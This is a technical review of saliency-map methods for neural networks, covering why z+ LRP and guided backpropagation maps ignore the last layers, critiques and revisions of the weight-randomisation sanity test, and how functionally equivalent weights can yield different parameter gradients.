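| A³ | (14, 13) and (13, 14) | 0.997 |

The starting vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but A³ turns them into (14, 13) and (13, 14), which would look the same as pictures. It turns (1, −2) into (−12, −15), almost the same pattern with every sign reversed (a whole-map reversal). Each application of A triples the part of a vector that lies along (1, 1) and leaves the part along (1, −1) unchanged. Repeated applications therefore make every vector almost parallel to (1, 1), except those that lie exactly along (1, −1).

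Changing one sign in A is enough to prevent the collapse. Let B have rows (2, −1) and (1, 2). Its columns are orthogonal. The columns of B² are (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and those of B³ are (2, 11) and (−11, 2), so they are orthogonal too. B rotates every vector by the same angle and stretches it by the same factor, so repeated multiplication by B doesn't change the angle between two vectors.

Negative entries can keep the columns from converging to one line, but they don't always. If both off-diagonal entries are −1, the columns of the third power are (14, −13) and (−13, 14), which still lie almost on one line.

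### How fast the collapse happens

The theorem describes an infinite product, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers of weights. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with VGG-16's layer sizes, treating each convolution as if its filters covered one position. The non-negative chains converged exponentially fast. Even when half the entries were zero, the columns agreed to within floating-point error after seven multiplications.

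The angles between columns shrink quickly when layers are wide, because each new column is a weighted sum of hundreds of old ones and most of the differences between them average out. If the matrix entries are drawn from a normal distribution and the negative ones are set to zero, each layer of N units shrinks the angles to about √(2.1/N) times their previous size. With 512 units, the angles become about 15 times smaller at each layer.

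Convolutions slow the collapse, because two units in different parts of the image may share no inputs. With filters that cover a single position, the collapse happens separately at each position. The last layers can still determine how much of the total score each region gets, but not which details stand out within it. Overlapping filters spread the collapse across the image. In the last convolutional block of ResNet-50, the grid is only 7 by 7, so a few successive 3 × 3 convolutions connect nearly all of it.

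The theorem doesn't specify what the surviving pattern looks like. Zheng and colleagues answer this for random weights, because their one-layer result also covers the z+ rule, which approximately returns the input image. They correctly object that the rank-one argument can't explain guided backpropagation, which keeps the negative weights. But unlike their result, that argument covers trained weights.

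### Tests on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using 200 images. They compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class. The two maps were nearly identical for the z+ rule, as they were for guided backpropagation. For the methods that don't converge, the SSIM between the two maps was between 0.4 and 0.8. In one photograph, the absolute differences between the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", both scaled to run from 0 to 1, added up to less than 0.0004.

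Randomising the weights from the last layer down produced the same two groups. For this comparison, Sixt and colleagues also computed the SSIM with one map inverted and kept the higher value, because a new last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole z+ map. The z+ rule starts from the logit and multiplies it only by non-negative shares, so every score in the map has the logit's sign. If the random weights make a positive logit negative, every score changes sign but the pattern stays the same. A signed comparison would count this as the largest possible change, although the last layer contributed only the logit's sign. Taking the higher value slightly favours similarity, but it couldn't bring the SSIM of unrelated maps close to 1.

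They also devised a more direct measure, cosine similarity convergence. It leaves the network's weights alone and replaces the scores at a chosen layer with random numbers. The steps are:

1. Run the image through the network as usual.
2. At the chosen layer, replace the backward scores with a random vector, and do the same again with a second random vector.
3. Send both down by the method's own rule.
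4. At each lower layer, compute the cosine between the two results. In a convolutional layer, do this separately at each position.

A complete collapse gives a cosine of 1, or −1 if one of the vectors comes out reversed. Sixt and colleagues followed 1,000 paths for each method, using five random vectors for each image. Every method except DeepLIFT and plain LRP reached a similarity of at least 0.99. For the z+ rule, the median came within a millionth of 1 even in the six-layer network. This measure doesn't randomise any weights, so Binder and colleagues' objection that randomising weights is not a fair way to judge LRP doesn't apply to it.

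Some of the methods that collapsed also use negative numbers. The αβ rule still converged with its most common setting, α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier, and it still converged considerably on ResNet-50. PatternNet replaces each unit's weights w with an estimate of the signal the unit responds to. This estimate is proportional to the covariance matrix of the unit's inputs multiplied by w. Multiplying by a covariance matrix pulls any vector towards the direction in which the inputs vary most, so the estimates for different units resemble one another before the backward pass begins. For a related method, PatternAttribution, Sixt and colleagues could show the collapse only by experiment.

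Users of these methods rarely noticed this effect, even though it is strong. Sixt and colleagues point out that the standard image collections mostly show one object per picture, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right thing. They also allow that the fault may do little harm in some uses, such as brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, where local features are predictive and there is no competing object. This is a reasonable defence of using such a map to locate the features, but not of using it to explain why the network chose the diagnosis.

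### Why plain LRP and DeepLIFT escape

The plain LRP rule is a gradient method in disguise. It gives unit i the score Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ/aⱼ) Rⱼ, because a unit that is on has a value equal to the sum of its contributions. (This leaves out biases.) If we write each score as Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ, the values cancel and leave

gᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ

which is the chain rule. At the bottom the score is xᵢgᵢ, or Gradient × Input. The z+ rule divides by the sum of the positive contributions instead, which is larger than aⱼ whenever there are negative ones, so nothing cancels.

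DeepLIFT compares the network's values for an image with its values for a reference input, such as a blurred copy, and passes back finite differences where backpropagation passes derivatives. It keeps positive and negative scores separately but lets them feed into each other. When a unit's value is above its reference value, the positive score it receives is

r⁺ = (W⁺)ᵀ r⁺(above) + (W⁻)ᵀ r⁻(above)

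where W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. A negative score that passes through a negative weight becomes positive.

Sixt and colleagues tested whether this mixing prevents the collapse by removing it from DeepLIFT. They let positive scores pass only through positive weights and negative scores only through negative ones, and the altered DeepLIFT collapsed as fast as the z+ rule. Since the two versions are otherwise the same, this is the best evidence that the theorem correctly explains the collapse. *Hidden Monotonicity* provides further evidence, using a different measure, that the original DeepLIFT depends on the last layers. After the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised, the signed Spearman correlation between the old and new DeepLIFT maps was only 0.27.

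### Composite and contrastive rules

Several researchers had noticed that LRP maps hardly depend on the class and had proposed repairs. One is a composite rule that uses plain LRP in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional ones. In VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, this keeps the scores distinct until they reach the convolutions. The maps then change when the last layers' weights change, but Sixt and colleagues found that mostly the local brightness changed, while the fine details stayed the same. ResNet-50 has a single fully connected layer, and the averaging step below it sends the same scores to every position, so the composite rule didn't prevent a collapse across the whole image.

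Contrastive LRP makes one map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes, scales each to add up to 1, subtracts the second from the first, and discards the negative results. In the example with A³, subtracting (13, 14)/27 from (14, 13)/27 leaves (0.037, −0.037). This remainder depends on the class, but it shrinks by a factor of three with every further multiplication by A. Scaling it up for display hides how little of the map it represents.

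Contrastive Excitation Backprop changes the rule only in the last fully connected layer, where it subtracts the shares that the layer would give if the signs of its weights were reversed. This introduces negative entries and makes the map more sensitive to the class. The layers below still use the z+ rule. Sixt and colleagues expect the maps to become insensitive again in a network with more fully connected layers.

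### Positive gradients in Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad

Discarding signs can cause a similar fault without a long chain of matrices. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average derivative, and Grad-CAM++ sets negative derivatives to zero before averaging. FullGrad takes the absolute values of the contributions from the input and from every layer's biases, then adds them up.

Suppose one feature map responds to a cat on the left of the picture and another to a dog on the right, so their values on the left and right are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cat logit's derivatives with respect to the two maps are 1 and −1, and the dog logit's are −1 and 1. Grad-CAM gives (1, 0) for the cat and (0, 1) for the dog. With absolute values, both classes get the map (1, 1), which shows everything the layer has detected.

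In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) tested this on VGG-16 by comparing several methods with versions that differ only in how they treat signs. For each photograph, they made maps for the most and least likely classes and computed the Spearman correlation between the two maps' HOG descriptions. A high correlation means the map hardly depends on the class.

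| Method | Favouring positive values, or ignoring signs | Letting both signs through |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation and plain gradient | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| LRP | 0.99 | 0.59 |

RectGrad passes a gradient back only where its product with the unit's value exceeds a threshold. The altered version also passes gradients back where that product is large and negative. The two forms of LRP are the z+ rule and the plain rule. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.37 and FullGrad scored 0.48, both far above Grad-CAM's score. The unsigned version of Grad-CAM reached 0.94 to 0.99 when applied to earlier layers.

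The paired design leaves the treatment of signs as the only likely cause. The size of the effect is less certain, because HOG doesn't distinguish a map from its reverse. Khakzar and colleagues also used a test that avoids this problem. In photographs with several kinds of object, they counted how often the brightest point of a class's map fell on that class's object. They then repeated the count using the top class's map for every object. Grad-CAM's score fell from 74 to 49 per cent, as it should for a method that distinguishes classes, while the unsigned version's fell only from 60 to 58 per cent. This matches the randomisation test, in which the unsigned version's maps stayed the same when the weights were random.

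### VarGrad and the missing gradient

VarGrad's scores are also never negative, because they are variances of the gradients at noisy copies of the input, whereas SmoothGrad averages those gradients. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* that VarGrad is independent of the gradient, and Adebayo and colleagues repeat this in *Sanity Checks*.

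This is because any part of the gradient that is the same for all the copies doesn't affect the variance. For f(x) = ax + bx², the gradient is a + 2bx. If the noise has variance σ², the variance of the gradient is 4b²σ², which doesn't depend on a. For a general smooth function, Seo and colleagues expand the gradient as a Taylor series around the input and find that only second and higher derivatives of the output remain in the variance.

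A method that doesn't depend on the gradient can still depend on the parameters, since b is a parameter too. But some changes to the weights have no effect on VarGrad. In the two-unit network from the start of this report, both units are well above zero at the input (2, 1), so a little noise doesn't switch either of them off. Every noisy copy of the input has the gradient (5, 3), so VarGrad is zero for both inputs. Changing the second output weight from 1 to −1 changes the gradient to (−1, 5), but VarGrad is still zero.

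The proof assumes a function with many continuous derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks. Seo and colleagues argue that smooth functions can approximate a ReLU network, but they didn't check the formula numerically because its sums are too large to compute. A ReLU network's gradient changes only when the noise switches a unit on or off, so VarGrad mostly measures how close the input is to such switches and how much they change the gradient.

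### Splitting a network into monotone parts

*Hidden Monotonicity* builds positive-only networks on purpose. It rewrites a trained ReLU network f as a difference g − h, where g and h have only non-negative weights and are therefore monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output. The key identity is

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

which moves every subtraction to the end of the calculation. The hope is that monotone networks are easier to explain, because nothing in them cancels.

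The matrices from earlier show the difficulty. B has one negative entry, and replacing it with its absolute value turns B into A. If we sort the paths through B³ into those with a positive product of weights, P, and those with a negative product, N, we get

B³ = P − N and A³ = P + N

where P has rows (8, 1) and (12, 8), and N, with its signs removed, has rows (6, 12) and (1, 6). The sum collapses towards one direction as the chain gets longer, while the difference does not. *Playing the Network Backward* proves that the gradient of any ReLU network is a difference of this kind, between two non-negative quantities that count positive and negative paths. The cancellation that makes gradients look noisy is thus also what preserves the last layers' influence.

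This explains why SplitLRP, which applies the plain LRP rule to the split network, hardly responded when the last three layers of VGG-16 were random. If no weight or activation is negative, every contribution is positive, and the plain rule becomes the z+ rule. *Hidden Monotonicity* attributes the failure to exploding gradients in the split network. The two explanations are compatible, because in the example each multiplication triples the shared part of the sum but increases the difference only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The shared part therefore soon becomes much larger than the rest.

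Two companion methods, SplitGrad and SplitCAM, remove some of the shared part. At each layer they subtract α times the product of all later weight matrices in absolute value. With α = 0 they use the raw gradients of the split network, and with α = 0.5 they use multiples of the ordinary gradient. Intermediate values of α can work better than either. In one layer of VGG-16, the brightest point of the SplitGrad map fell on the object in 40 per cent of images with α = 0, 96 per cent with α = 0.35 and 90 per cent with α = 0.5.

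*Hidden Monotonicity* also says that these two methods depend exceptionally strongly on the learned weights, but its own randomisation results are mixed. The SSIM between their maps for the trained network and for the partly random one was 0.09 to 0.32, lower than for any of the standard methods. However, their Spearman correlations were 0.10 to 0.73, against 0.08 for Gradient × Input and 0.10 for Integrated Gradients, and their HOG similarity was 0.68 to 0.80, against 0.19 for the plain gradient. The comparison is also uneven, because the split maps came from middle layers and most of the others from the input.

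## Is the randomisation test a fair judge of an explanation method?

The randomisation test was designed to check whether a map changes when the weights do. Researchers soon also used it to rank methods, assuming that the more a map changes, the better the method. Binder and colleagues object mainly to this use of the test to rank methods.

They start from a conflict between two tests. In the first, they used three image classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced a map's 30 highest-scoring patches one by one with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph, and recorded how far the probability of the class fell. A faster fall is a better result for the map. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients (IG). But in the second, the randomisation test, guided backpropagation does much worse than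 those three.

The conflict doesn't prove that the randomisation test is at fault. ImageNet photographs mostly show one object, so a guided backpropagation map, which outlines the object regardless of the class, will highlight good patches to blur. Randomising the last layers can reveal that the map would have been the same for another class, but blurring patches for only one class per photograph can't. Binder and colleagues also accept that blurring is an imperfect test, because it produces unrealistic images and the results depend on how the patches are altered. So the case against the randomisation test has to rest on their other arguments.

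### Why noise gets an excellent score

The test counts low similarity as good, and noise has very low similarity to other noise. In the part of SSIM that compares the patterns of two patches, the covariance averages zero for unrelated noise, which leaves

C / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the patches and C is a small constant. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each variance is 1/12. With the usual constant for that range, C = 0.0009, the result is about 0.005. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise every time would get an almost perfect score.

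Binder and colleagues prove that no method can have a lower expected SSIM than one that produces random noise, as long as the covariance between the maps isn't negative. They show that the Spearman correlation and the mean squared difference have the same weakness. When each map is scaled so that its squared scores average 1, two unrelated maps with scores averaging zero have a mean squared difference of 2. The gradient and IG came close to 2 in their experiments, which they regard as a sign of noise.

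We can easily detect pure noise, though, by computing the map twice for the same trained network, because fresh noise gives two unrelated maps. The gradient gives the same map both times, so if its map changes after randomisation, the new weights caused the change, however noisy the map looks. The argument therefore doesn't invalidate the gradient's pass.

Noise in the maps undermines the test's ranking of methods. Suppose a method's maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.8. If we add independent noise to each map, with the same variance as the map, the covariance stays the same and the variances double, so the correlation falls to 0.4. The method now looks much more sensitive to the weights, but only because its maps got worse.

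### How much should a faithful map change?

If the lower layers of a network don't respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't either, whether their weights are trained or random. A faithful map should give the pixel a score near zero in both cases, and every such pixel makes the two maps more alike.

This argument applies mostly to unsigned comparisons, because random output weights make a gradient map's expected signed correlation zero anyway. Binder and colleagues agree that the problem is worst with absolute scores.

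Skip connections can preserve even more, because they carry the signal past a layer regardless of its weights. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the end of ResNet-34 and found that the network's 1,000 logits before and after were clearly correlated. The LRP map for the correct class also changed little, because most of the score travelled through the skip connection. The part that travelled through the random weights changed a lot but was smaller.

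Suppose the skip connection contributes (3, 1) to the gradient for two pixels and the weighted path contributes (0.5, −0.2), so the gradient is (3.5, 0.8). If randomising the weighted path changes its contribution to (−0.4, 0.3), the gradient becomes (2.6, 1.3), and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.97. An accurate method has to return similar maps before and after randomisation because the network still computes nearly the same function.

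That objection is a good one against randomising a single layer inside a network with skip connections. It is much weaker against a cascade, which starts by randomising the output layer, because skip connections can't bypass that layer. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet fell to chance as soon as they randomised one layer, whether they started from the top or the bottom.

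### Strong activations after randomisation

Binder and colleagues' last argument concerns units with large values. Suppose a unit receives input from a strong group and a weak group of units, where every value in the strong group is at least K times every value in the weak group. We draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and call the sum of the strong group's contributions L and the sum of the weak group's S. We then ask how often S is at least as large as L.

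Both sums are normally distributed with mean zero. With m units in each group, values of 10 and 1, and weights with standard deviation s, L has standard deviation 10s√m and S has s√m. The ratio S/L then follows a Cauchy distribution, and given that L is positive,

P(S ≥ L) = ½ − arctan(10)/π ≈ 0.032

The weak group therefore outweighs the strong one about 3 per cent of the time. Regions with strong activations tend to dominate the output after randomisation, as they did before, so they tend to dominate the map too.

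The condition that L is positive matters because L is negative in half of all draws, and S is then nearly always the larger number. Without the condition, the weak group therefore has the higher score exactly half the time. Its score is larger in absolute size about 6 per cent of the time. The theorem thus gives another reason why the sizes of scores survive randomisation, but no reason why their signs should.

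The result also depends on the sizes of the groups. If the weak group has 100 times as many units, its total is the larger one 25 per cent of the time, again given that L is positive. Binder and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the activations of three trained networks and found them low, partly because many of the units are close to zero.

The step from activations to maps requires a method that gives a larger score to a larger positive contribution. This has been proved for Gradient × Input, one version of LRP, and Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because a unit's derivative with respect to an activation is the weight, whatever the activation's value. It also covers only one unit, and the evidence that whole networks behave this way comes from looking at maps.

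Binder and colleagues suggest measuring the change only at pixels the lower layers respond to, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. They admit that both changes to the test are hard to define for networks in general. They also accept the original principle that changing the weights should change the explanation. In their view, the similarity score can still be used to check whether randomisation has an effect, but not to rank the methods that pass.

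### The choice of task

Even a simple pass or fail may depend on the test images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains nothing but a digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a random network may also respond to it. The two maps would then look similar however good the method was.

In causal terms, the task influences both the weights and the images, so it confounds the effect of the weights on the map. Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging over several tasks t that could have produced the image x:

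Σₜ P(t | x) × (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′))

where S is the map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random one. The original test uses only the natural task.

They then built tasks in which the correct map is known and should differ from a random network's:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit.
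- They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the first of two groups of classes, the one that included espresso, so the network had to ignore the other picture.

Guided backpropagation passed each time, as did the plain gradient where Yona and Greenfeld tested it. In the paired pictures, for example, the maps for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while those for a random network highlighted both pictures. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient and may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

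This doesn't answer the main criticism of guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld replaced all the weights at once, so the maps may have changed just because guided backpropagation depends on the weights of the early layers. They took its failure on ordinary MNIST from the 2018 results, which came from the experiments with the faulty code, so the contrast between tasks may be smaller than they thought. The espresso test also can't show whether a map depends on the class. Every label came from the same group, so a network could learn to filter out the baboon in its convolutional layers, and a map that ignored the class would still be correct. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye. But their warning about pictures with a single object is sound, and it applies equally to the test in which Binder and colleagues blurred patches.

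*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* tests IG on both Inception and BERT, a language model that the researchers had trained further to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The final multiplication by the input had kept the image maps similar after randomisation, but it made little difference for text, where the median cosine similarity was close to zero with or without it.

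The likely reason is how text scores are added up. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, IG scores every number, and the researchers sum these into one score per word. Suppose a word's scores are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 in the trained network and −0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 in the random one. The sizes are identical, but the sums are 0.2 and −0.4. Summing the scores turns a change of sign into a change of size, which is visible even in a display that leaves out signs.

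The paper concludes that maps are more sensitive to random weights for text than for images. This conclusion depends on the measure, because the paper used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When it used the signed Spearman correlation for both, the typical value was close to zero for each.

### Two repairs

Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two modified tests in *Sanity Checks Revisited* and examined them at greater length in *A Fresh Look*. Both papers call the original test the Model Parameter Randomisation Test, or MPRT.

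Smooth MPRT tries to remove the noise before comparing the maps:

1. Make 50 copies of the image with a little random noise added to each.
2. Compute a map for every copy with the trained network, and average the maps.
3. Randomise some layers, and average the maps of the same copies again.
4. Compare the two averages using SSIM.

Hedström and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 ImageNet images. The similarity scores of the gradient methods rose markedly, which counts against them, while those of guided backpropagation and the z+ rule barely changed. This supports Binder and colleagues' claim that noise had made the gradient score better than it should. However, the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging may leave some noise, but on these figures the noise it removed accounts for only about a tenth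 of the gap.

Smooth MPRT also tests something other than the original method. SmoothGrad itself averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input, so the test can hardly distinguish the gradient from SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people who use a noisy method will see the noise in its explanations.

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into 100 bins and calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is low if most scores fall into a few bins and high if they are spread out. If pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i,

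entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after all the weights are randomised. For example, if 90 per cent of the scores are in one bin and 10 per cent in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomisation spreads them evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39, and the result is (1.39 − 0.33)/0.33, or about 3.2. A method that always returns the same kind of noise gets a result near zero, because its entropy is already high before randomisation. The test takes little compute because it needs only two maps per image.

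A histogram doesn't record where the scores are in the map. If randomisation moves all the high scores from a cat to a dog, the entropy stays the same and the result is zero. Reversing the sign of every score also gives zero, because it only mirrors the histogram. Efficient MPRT can therefore miss changes that matter a great deal to someone reading the map.

Its rankings differed considerably from those of the original test, with guided backpropagation moving above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. No method ranked first on every task. In some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly below random numbers, which makes the scores hard to accept as a measure of quality.

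Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the original randomisation test (MPRT) and its two revised versions, Efficient MPRT and Smooth MPRT. They disturbed the images or the weights and checked whether each test's results stayed the same after slight disturbances and changed after severe ones. A perfect test would score 1, and all the scores lay between 0.52 and 0.74. The revised versions were modest improvements on this measure. Over 16 combinations of task and explanation methods, Efficient MPRT scored highest in nine and Smooth MPRT in seven. The original scored between 0.001 and 0.14 below the winner, and it beat one of the two revised versions in eight of the 16.

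### Starting from the bottom

Binder and colleagues suggested that randomising from the input upwards might work better, because it removes the strong activations that remain when randomising from the output downwards. When Hedström and colleagues tried this, every method's explanations changed more, SSIM fell faster, and the methods differed less. Guided backpropagation and the z+ rule, which had seemed almost unaffected by the weights, now responded to them.

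Hedström and colleagues see this as an argument for randomising the early layers first, since that disrupts the network's calculations more thoroughly. But this order can also hide the fault that the original test found. The z+ rule loses the influence of the last layers as it works back through the network, and guided backpropagation depends mainly on the early layers. Randomising the early layers first immediately changes both maps, and after that we can't tell whether the last layers had any effect. Efficient MPRT has the same limitation because it randomises every layer. To find out whether a map depends on the layers that choose the class, we have to randomise only those layers.

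### How researchers score the test now

Recent papers vary in which layers they randomise and in how they treat signs. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, gave new weights to ten randomly chosen layers and scored the change in each map as

1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the old and new maps. A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.1, and so does −0.9. If every score in a map changes sign, r is −1 and the result is zero, the same as for a map that didn't change at all.

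This is a risk in their experiments because all their classifiers choose between two classes. If such a network has a single output, reversing the signs of its output weights reverses every decision and every IG score, so the formula would show no dependence on the weights.

Cedro and Chlebus ran the test on pet photographs, with 32 images for each of three training runs. They found that the IG maps changed by 0.71 for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and by 0.99 for one first trained on ImageNet. They conclude that pretraining strengthens the link between maps and learned weights. That may be right, but the lower figure is hard to interpret because the test takes the absolute value of each correlation. A change of 0.71 means that |r| averaged 0.29, and the correlations could have been mostly positive, mostly negative or a mixture.

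Taking the absolute value also limits how much change we can expect coarse maps to show. Two unrelated maps with 49 independent scores, the size of a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid, have an average |r| of about 0.11 by chance, so the change would average about 0.89. Grad-CAM's 0.90 on the pretrained network was the lowest of the five methods, but it is about as high as we could expect.

The comparison of small and large networks is also complicated because ten layers make up more than half of ResNet-18 but only about a tenth of ResNet-101. Even so, the larger network's maps changed more for every method except Grad-CAM.

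The "absolute" correlations in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* may have the same problem with signs. The paper's rank correlation also dropped more steeply than its Pearson correlation when the final linear layer was random.

Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, keep the sign of the correlation. Their method explains why a network represents two inputs, such as pictures of a bee and a fly, as similar or different. Without using gradients, it hides random parts of one picture and records how the distance between the two representations changes. For the bee and the fly, they randomised the network from the top down and reported the Spearman correlation after each of 16 steps. It ranged from 0.28 to −0.27 and was negative at each of the last 12 steps. With absolute values, the −0.27 near the end would have looked like a return to the similarity of the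 second step.

Meijer and Bos also randomised each layer on its own, which gave correlations between 0.10 and 0.92. So at least one layer had little effect on the map by itself, which the cascades could not have shown. They based their verdict mostly on looking at the maps, which lost their structure after the first step of either cascade.

Taking the absolute value is sometimes reasonable. Sixt and colleagues deliberately allowed for reversed z+ maps because they wanted to compare only the patterns. The safest practice is to report both the signed and unsigned values, along with their spread across images.

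### What a pass and a fail each license

Little can be concluded about a method from the fact that it passes the test. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. It adds that SmoothGrad passes even though its map after randomisation is a noisy edge drawing instead of pure noise, so a method can pass while its map still shows much of the image. Hedström and colleagues found that the explanations from every method they tested changed to some degree, and concluded that all of the methods pass the yes/no version of the test.

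Researchers can also modify a method until it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) does this for Gradient × Input and LRP by making the classes compete. The modified method uses the gradients of all the logits and zeroes the scores of pixels it treats as irrelevant to the chosen class. This may well improve the maps. But randomising the weights would also change which pixels are zeroed, and that alone would make the maps less similar, even if the remaining scores still mostly copied the image. The paper calls for tests that disrupt the network less.

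Failing the test can support a strong conclusion, provided that the researchers randomised the layers in question, confirmed that the output changed, and found the maps from before and after more alike than maps from unrelated networks would be. If a map keeps its pattern when the last layers are randomised, it can't explain why those layers gave one class a higher score than another. Adebayo and colleagues went further and called methods that fail inadequate for debugging a model or explaining what it has learned. That is too broad for a method that depends only on the early layers, since its map could still help to find a fault in those layers.

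If a method fails only the unsigned comparison, the conclusion is even narrower, because its signed scores do reflect the change in the network. If the randomised network still gives nearly the same outputs, as ResNet-34 did with one random layer, an unchanged map is not a failure.

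## Can two models that behave identically have different gradients?

If two settings of the weights give the same outputs for every possible input, their input gradients agree wherever they exist, but their parameter gradients can differ greatly. If two models share only their class probabilities, the input gradients of their logits can differ, even in sign. If they share only their decisions, almost any gradient can differ.

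The case of identical outputs follows from the definition of a derivative. The input gradient for feature i is the limit of

(f(x + teᵢ) − f(x)) / t

as t shrinks to zero, where eᵢ is a step of one unit in feature i. This expression contains only outputs, so the weights can affect it only by affecting the outputs. A good map should therefore change when new weights change the function, as in a randomisation test, and stay the same when they don't.

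### Changing the weights but not the function

The network f(x) = v × ReLU(wx) has one input and one ReLU unit. If we multiply the incoming weight w by a positive number c, the unit's value is multiplied by c, and dividing the outgoing weight v by c keeps f(x) the same. The table shows the effect of c = 10 at x = 1.

| | w = 3, v = 2 | w = 30, v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| ∂f/∂x | 6 | 6 |
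| ∂f/∂w | 2 | 0.2 |
| ∂f/∂v | 3 | 30 |

The input gradient is the product vw, which stays the same. One parameter gradient is multiplied by ten, and the other is divided by ten.

With a different kind of unit, even the signs of the parameter gradients can change. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). We can therefore reverse the signs of both weights in f(x) = v × tanh(wx) without changing the output. The parameter gradients are

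∂f/∂v = tanh(wx) and ∂f/∂w = vx × (1 − tanh²(wx))

and both change sign. The input gradient, vw × (1 − tanh²(wx)), does not.

These are two of the three symmetries that Shen (2023) describes in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*. If the unit has a bias, the bias has to change along with the incoming weights. The third symmetry applies to any activation function: we can reorder the units of a hidden layer, as long as each unit keeps its own weights. A layer of ten tanh units has 10! × 2¹⁰ equivalent settings, or about 3.7 billion.

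Two networks that compute the same function can also have different hidden values. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer linear networks, which compute W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden values but not the output. In one of their examples, the hidden values for a set of items form an elephant when plotted, and the network still does its task perfectly. They found that hidden values can vary much less in networks that have to withstand noise in their weights. Grad-CAM uses hidden values and the derivatives with respect to them, so two networks that compute the same function can have different Grad-CAM maps. Rescaling a feature map doesn't change the Grad-CAM map, because the derivative with respect to that feature map scales by the inverse factor.

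Software can compute different input gradients for two such networks only where some step of the calculation has a kink. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so software has to choose a value there. In *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, Bolte and Pauwels (2020) wrote the same function in three ways and differentiated each with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. At t = 0, TensorFlow returned 0 for ReLU(t), 1 for ReLU(−t) + t, and ½ for their average. The three derivatives agree everywhere else. Such errors can occur even when the function as a whole has no kink. For example, the second version minus the first is zero for every t, but TensorFlow gives it a slope of 1 at t = 0.

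Few inputs land exactly on a kink, but an all-black image, a common baseline for Integrated Gradients (IG), puts every unit on one if the network has no biases and black is zero. Bolte and Pauwels also prove that integrating the software's derivatives along a straight line gives the true change in output, so the IG scores still add up to that change.

### How far parameter gradients can vary

Engineers use parameter gradients to decide which parts of a network to remove, assuming that parts with larger gradients are more important. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested whether these decisions stay the same when the weights are changed without changing the network's function.

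Most of the tests concern attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how information moves between positions in a text. A head has a query matrix and a key matrix, and only their product affects the output. We can therefore multiply one by c and divide the other by c, as with the ReLU unit. If a is the squared size of the gradient for the matrix we multiply, and b is that for the matrix we divide, the size S of the combined gradient is given by

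S² = a/c² + bc²

This has a minimum of 2√(ab) but no maximum. For the ReLU unit, a = 4 and b = 9, so S is 3.6 at c = 1 and 30 at c = 10, and its minimum is 3.5. Each head can have its own c, so Kim could prove that any ranking of the heads is possible without changing any output, as long as no gradient is zero. In one layer of a trained language model, factors between 0.159 and 4.53 were enough to reverse the ranking of all 12 heads.

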